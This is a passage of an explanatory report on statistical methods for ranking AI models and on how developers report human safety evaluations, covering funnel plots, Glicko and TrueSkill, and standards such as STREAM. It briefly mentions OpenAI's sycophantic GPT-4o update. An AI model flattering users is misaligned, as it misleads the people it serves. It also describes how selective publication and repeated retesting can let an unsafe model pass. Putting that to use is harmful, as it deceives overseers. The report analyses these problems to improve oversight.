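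| 400 | 12% to 18% | 9% to 21% |
| 1,600 | 13% to 17% | 12% to 18% |

The outer limits matter when there are many institutions. If 4,000 hospitals all had a true death rate of 15%, about 200 would fall outside the inner limits by chance, but only about 8 outside the outer ones. The plot clearly shows that a death rate of 25% is unremarkable at a hospital with 25 cases and alarming at one with 400.

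A funnel plot accounts only for chance. *Using clinical variables and drug prescription data to control for confounding* used one to show hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Adding clinical details and prescriptions to the adjustment for patients' health changed the range of adjusted rates from 6.7–22.3% to 7.3–23.8%. A hospital's position in the funnel therefore depends on how well the analyst has adjusted for its patients' health.

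Funnel plots suit institutions that should perform about equally, so they are a poor choice for a general AI leaderboard. If models' true scores have a spread of 40 points and each model has about 5,000 votes, around 80% of models will fall outside the inner limits, which shows only that models differ. The plots are better for comparing copies of one model run by several companies, where the results should be the same. They could also show which raters call unusually many answers harmful, allowing for how many answers each has judged. A rater outside the limits may be careless or may have noticed something that others missed, so the plot justifies reviewing the answers but not deleting the ratings.

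### Newcomers in chess and video games

Competitive games have to rate people who have hardly played. Elo ratings give a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. The statistician Mark Glickman designed the Glicko system to improve on Elo by adding a rating deviation, which works like a standard error. A new player starts at 1,500 with a deviation of 350.

The deviation determines how far each result moves a rating. If a newcomer beats an established player rated 1,500 (with a deviation of 50), the newcomer's rating jumps by about 175 points and the deviation falls to 248. If the winner were another established 1,500 player, the rating would rise by only 7 points. The deviation grows again when a player is inactive:

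new deviation = √(old deviation² + c² × periods without play),

up to the initial 350. The constant c sets how quickly old results lose their value. With c at 34.6, a deviation of 50 takes 100 periods to return to 350.

Unlike chess players, most AI models don't change once they are released, but a retired model's score still reflects the voters and prompts of its time. Leaderboard operators could show this by widening a model's margin of error after it leaves the leaderboard. They would have to estimate how fast to widen it from data, for example by bringing old models back and measuring how far their scores had moved.

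Glicko reports uncertainty but doesn't say how to rank by it. After one win the newcomer has a rating of 1,675, which could put them at the top of a small club. TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for matching players on Xbox Live, deals with this by ranking players on a cautious estimate:

displayed skill = estimated skill − 3 × standard deviation.

New players start with an estimated skill of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, so their displayed skill, which is the estimate minus three standard deviations, is 0. They can play immediately, but they need good results to rank highly. In their 2006 paper, Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel tested the system on games from the trial version of Halo 2 and found that its estimates settled faster than Elo's. This result supports the estimates but not the choice to subtract three standard deviations, which is a matter of policy.

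On Arena's scale, a new model with 1,500 points from 1,000 votes would have a cautious score of 1,467. It would rank below an established model with 1,490 points from 20,000 votes, whose cautious score would be 1,483. If the new model's raw score stayed at 1,500, it would overtake the established model after about 3,600 votes. Unlike shrinkage, this rule needs no group average, so it works with few competitors and treats unknown companies the same as famous ones. But it ranks every good new model too low at first, which matters more when models stay at the top for only a few weeks.

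The rule also reduces the advantage of testing many private versions. When a developer lists the best of 27 equally good versions, the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval is above the version's true score about half the time. Setting it three standard errors below the estimate cuts this to about 4% of the time, though with 500 versions it would again be about half. If all the versions have the same number of votes, the luckiest still ranks first.

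To be cautious about safety, a ranking of models by danger should instead add a margin for uncertainty to each model's failure rate, so that an untested model starts among the most dangerous. Suppose one model has no failures in 20 tests and another has three in 300. The raw rates are 0% and 1%, but the 95% upper bounds are 14% and 2.6%, so the evidence that the second model is safe is stronger.

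### Grades with a known error rate

Broad grades can hide uncertainty as easily as ranks do, unless someone works out how often they put institutions in the wrong order. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) developed a method for working this out and used it to grade 97 large US employers on racial discrimination. The data came from an experiment in which the researchers randomly assigned distinctively Black or white names to about 84,000 fictitious job applications.

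Their method treats each pair of employers as an optional bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns one point, putting it in the wrong order costs four, and giving both the same grade scores zero. If p is the probability that the first employer discriminates more, ranking it as worse is worthwhile when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4,

which means that p must exceed 80%. A computer then looks for the set of grades with the best expected total over all pairs. The grades have to be consistent, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must also be worse than C.

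The method produced three grades when it used only each employer's own results and the spread across employers. Those grades explained about 19% of the variation in discrimination. Adding information about industries produced four grades, which explained 47%. Employers with the worst of the four grades contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants.

Kline and colleagues expect 5.2% of all pairs of employers to be in the wrong order, but that total includes pairs with equal grades, which can't be in the wrong order. The expected rank correlation of 0.32 is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 37% of pairs are in the right order and 58% share a grade. Among pairs with different grades, then, about 12% are in the wrong order, which is the more relevant figure for a reader comparing a good employer with a bad one.

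This standard is much looser than the one for joint rank intervals, which limits the chance of even one false claim. In the earlier example, five AI models had scores of 1,485, 1,470, 1,464, 1,450 and 1,430, with margins of 8 points, and joint intervals put them in three tiers. If only the votes are known, the 80% rule gives each model its own grade, because a gap of 5 points is enough. The weakest claim, that the model with 1,470 points beats the one with 1,464, has a 15% chance of being wrong, but only about 1.6% of the ten pairs should be in the wrong order. That is probably accurate enough for someone choosing a chatbot.

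The method uses the employers' own results to estimate how much employers differ. This works with 97 employers but would be unreliable with six AI models. AI models are also replaced quickly, and adding a new one can change the grades of models whose own results haven't changed. In place of industry, a ranking of AI models could use the developer or the release date, but using a developer's record would again favour famous companies.

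The penalty for error can be set higher for safety. If a wrong order is penalized 50 times as heavily as a right one is rewarded, the method separates two models only when their order is at least 98% likely to be right. The method can give two models the same grade without penalty, but a developer has to either release a new model or hold it back, and sharing a grade with an older model doesn't show that the new one is safe.

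### Who chooses what counts?

Hospitals have little control over which results enter Medicare's death rates, because Medicare calculates them from its own payment records. A hospital also can't treat the same patients many times and report only the best outcome. Other measures rely on hospitals' own reports. According to CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, hospitals that don't submit the required data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase.

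AI developers have more freedom because they decide which versions to test privately, and for many safety evaluations they also choose the experts, the number of attempts and what to publish. Minimum counts and intervals work only if the published results are all the results or a fair sample of them. A developer can meet a 1,000-vote minimum with each of 27 versions and still mislead readers by publishing the result for only one.

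Repeated testing causes a similar problem in safety decisions. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of tests and passes if it has no failures in 20. It has a 12% chance of passing on the first attempt, but if the developer makes small changes that don't fix the problem and repeats the 20 tests, up to five attempts in all, the chance that it passes at least once is 48%. The model would be much less likely to pass if the developer counted all 100 tests together, because it should fail about ten of them.

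## What should a report of human judgments state, and do developers state it?

A report of human judgments should state how many people took part and how they were chosen, how uncertain the result is, what result would have changed the verdict, and how large an effect the study could have missed. Anthropic usually states how many people it asked, and for several tests it has published a threshold set in advance. Readers mostly have to work out for themselves how large an effect a test could have missed. Developers have based important verdicts on staff surveys, but none of the main voluntary standards has detailed rules for such surveys.

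### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Many concern people, because experts often grade the answers or take the test themselves for comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

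| Detail | STREAM | Trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of graders and of experts who took the test | Number in each group, and how many enrolled, finished and entered the analysis |
| Recruitment | Qualifications, and how the developer found them | Whom they represent, and how well the sample matches that population |
| Uncertainty | An interval or standard error for each score | Size of the effect, with a 95% interval |
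| Decision rule | Scores that would indicate or rule out danger, and when the developer set them | Main outcome and smallest effect that matters, registered in advance |
| Power | No criterion, only advice for uplift trials | Sample size calculated in advance |

The trial guidelines would require much larger studies than developers now run. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier evidence is lacking. A study needs about 170 to 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the guidelines' threshold of p < 0.005. Testing whether the effect differs between novices and experts takes roughly four times as many people.

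Setting a decision rule in advance doesn't ensure that a study is large enough to apply it. In one of STREAM's invented examples, an uplift of 30 percentage points is one of five signs of elevated risk. Suppose a developer tests for that uplift with ten people per group. If the model raises the success rate from 35% to 65%, the observed gap will reach 30 points in only 60% of studies. If the model has no effect and half the participants would succeed anyway, the gap will reach 30 points in 13% of studies.

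An interval can also meet STREAM's criterion while leaving out the largest source of error, because developers choose which measure of uncertainty to report. In the earlier example of three raters, treating their ratings as independent made the standard error look about a sixth of its true size. STREAM's other criteria help, because a reader who knows there were only three raters can see that the interval is too narrow.

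For automated tests, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends that evaluators say whether they are estimating a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark or on the wider set of similar questions. Developers who survey their staff should likewise say whether the result describes only the people who answered or the whole staff.

All of this guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply.

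The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This wording sets no minimum number of participants. It would allow a small study with a clear result. But a developer could not reasonably use it to defend a trial that had ten people per group and found no significant effect.

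The voluntary standards do not cover staff surveys. STREAM warns that its criteria are not sufficient for uplift trials or red teaming, and the trial guidelines apply only to randomised experiments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft on automated tests and says that guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that reports of red teaming and controlled studies describe participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the model.

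### What happened when researchers tried to repeat human evaluations

In 2022, Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a detailed reporting form for language researchers. It has questions on how many people judged the output, how the researchers recruited them, and what statistical power the sample had.

The ReproHum project, which tests whether published human evaluations can be repeated, found that most papers left out details needed to repeat them. In 2023 Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues estimated that outsiders could repeat only about 5% of recent evaluations from public information, or about 20% if the authors supplied details they had not published. When researchers did repeat evaluations, they found little agreement in either the scores or the conclusions.

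Besides missing details, the project found flaws in all but one of the experiments it chose for a coordinated set of repeats. These flaws made it questionable to repeat the experiments unchanged. A complete datasheet might have revealed the flaws sooner, though it would not have fixed them.

Other fields have done somewhat better. According to the trial guidelines, about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences hold up when researchers test them on new data, and the effects are typically less than half as large as first reported. Journals that require authors to share data publish more reproducible results. This is some evidence that disclosure rules work, although careful researchers may also prefer such journals.

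### What developers disclose

The table shows how much detail outsiders get about four of the human evaluations behind Anthropic's safety verdicts in 2026. The last column is derived from the published counts and scores.

| Evaluation | People | Who they were | Sign of danger stated by Anthropic | Result compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, staff survey | 16 | Technical staff, including some from general research and infrastructure | "Many affirmative responses" | 14% to 56% of staff expecting replacement, on the first answers |
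| Mythos Preview, expert panel | "Over a dozen" | Specialists | Top rating from at least a third, and no fewer than three | Up to 21% of such experts giving the top rating, if there were 13 |
| Mythos Preview, virology trial | 12 with the model | PhD biologists | Average below 1.8 critical failures | An average of 2.7 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview, written plans | 10 | Biologists | One workable plan that the model substantially aided | Up to 26% of such people succeeding |

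The numerical thresholds for Mythos Preview are clearly better than the wording of the February survey, because they let a reader check how close a result was and make it harder for a developer to reinterpret an awkward one. But a separate threshold for each test doesn't show what Anthropic would have concluded if the panel had reached its threshold and the virology trial had not.

Describing participants only by job title or degree also leaves out whether they all came from one professional network or were unusually interested in AI. A developer could address this with two sentences in the card, stating where it looked for participants and how many people declined.

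Even the number of people who gave judgments can be unclear. For example, the Mythos 5.1 verdict may have come from fewer than ten experts. If none of nine experts gives a model the top rating, up to 28% of all similar experts might still give it that rating, at 95% confidence. With four experts, the limit is 53%.

OpenAI gave even less detail about the testers who had doubts about its sycophantic GPT-4o update, saying only that there were "some". An outsider can't tell whether that means two out of fifty or ten out of twelve, and the second would have been a much stronger reason to delay the launch.

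The best evidence for comparing developers is an audit of how they reported automated tests in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three system cards against STREAM. It counted 23 criteria instead of STREAM's 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. The table shows the test that each developer reported most fully.

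| System card | Criteria at least partly met, best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one card, so developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two developers included. None of the three cards stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

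One of the audit's examples shows how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, later used its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct choice. In that harder format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gap that did not appear in the easier one. Comparing the 59% scores with those of human experts is also misleading, because the experts had taken the harder version.

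The audit is limited evidence about current practice. The cards came out before STREAM, and the three auditors had helped write the standard. They sent their judgments to the developers for comment, and had the overall impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. They excluded uplift trials and red teaming, so the audit is only indirect evidence about how developers report human evaluations.

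The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a broader review, found some of the same weaknesses in developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set capability thresholds. It says the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. If a threshold isn't numerical, even a precise estimate can't show whether a model has crossed it.

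### Cost, secrecy and time

Large trials are expensive. Experts earn $200 an hour in one of STREAM's examples. At that rate, 16 hours of work from each of the 340 to 600 people that the trial guidelines imply would cost about $1.1 million to $1.9 million, before bonuses, graders and equipment. A leading developer could afford this, but finding several hundred suitable biologists would be harder.

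Developers can reasonably run a smaller trial to save money, but cost is a poor reason for not reporting the trial's limits. A card could include the sentence "With ten people per group, this trial had an 18% chance of detecting an uplift of half a standard deviation." McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can be useful if evaluators don't overstate what they show, and they found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of their criteria.

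Developers have a stronger case for keeping some details secret than others. Naming a pathogen or describing a successful method could help an attacker, and publishing techniques for getting the most out of a model could help attackers or competitors. Publishing the number of participants, the confidence interval and the chance of missing an effect carries little such risk. Privacy can be a concern when a panel has only three members from a small field, so STREAM lets developers leave out anything likely to identify individual graders.

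Release schedules are the hardest constraint. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, the one for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. The gaps were 45 and 39 days, both too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

A developer can still prepare much of a study before the model is ready by recruiting a standing panel, choosing the tasks, calculating the sample size and registering the decision rule. It also doesn't need a new trial for every release. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5, so results for Fable 5 could serve as a conservative estimate for Opus 5, unless Opus 5 was unusually good at biology.

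A developer could add the results of a longer trial to a model's card later, as Anthropic did with a list of corrections two days after the date on the Fable 5 card. The results would come too late for the original decision but could lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards. Under STREAM, a card should also report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which would show readers when a verdict had been rushed.

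### Outside review of private evidence

When a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM lets the developer show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the card. The developer then gets the same credit as for publishing the detail. In a useful statement, the reviewer would specify which records they saw, how many people took part, whether any answers had changed or gone missing, and when the developer had set its decision rule, rather than just assure readers that the tests were rigorous.

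The reviewer also needs to be free to disagree in public. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It corrects its reports if it finds errors or changes its mind. Reviewers' access to the evidence is also valuable. When METR reviewed the evidence on Opus 4.6, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

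Review can't make a small study more precise. The trial guidelines distinguish between checking that researchers did what they claimed and repeating the study with new participants. A government institute could privately repeat a study with the same tasks and new experts, then publish only the combined result and its uncertainty interval. This would add evidence as well as catch mistakes, but it would take more time and draw on the same limited pool of experts.

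The EU's code requires developers who sign it to use independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal, because very few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU office that supervises these models is also short of staff, and a report by the policy group Pour Demain recommends expanding the office's supervisory team to at least 160 people by 2030.
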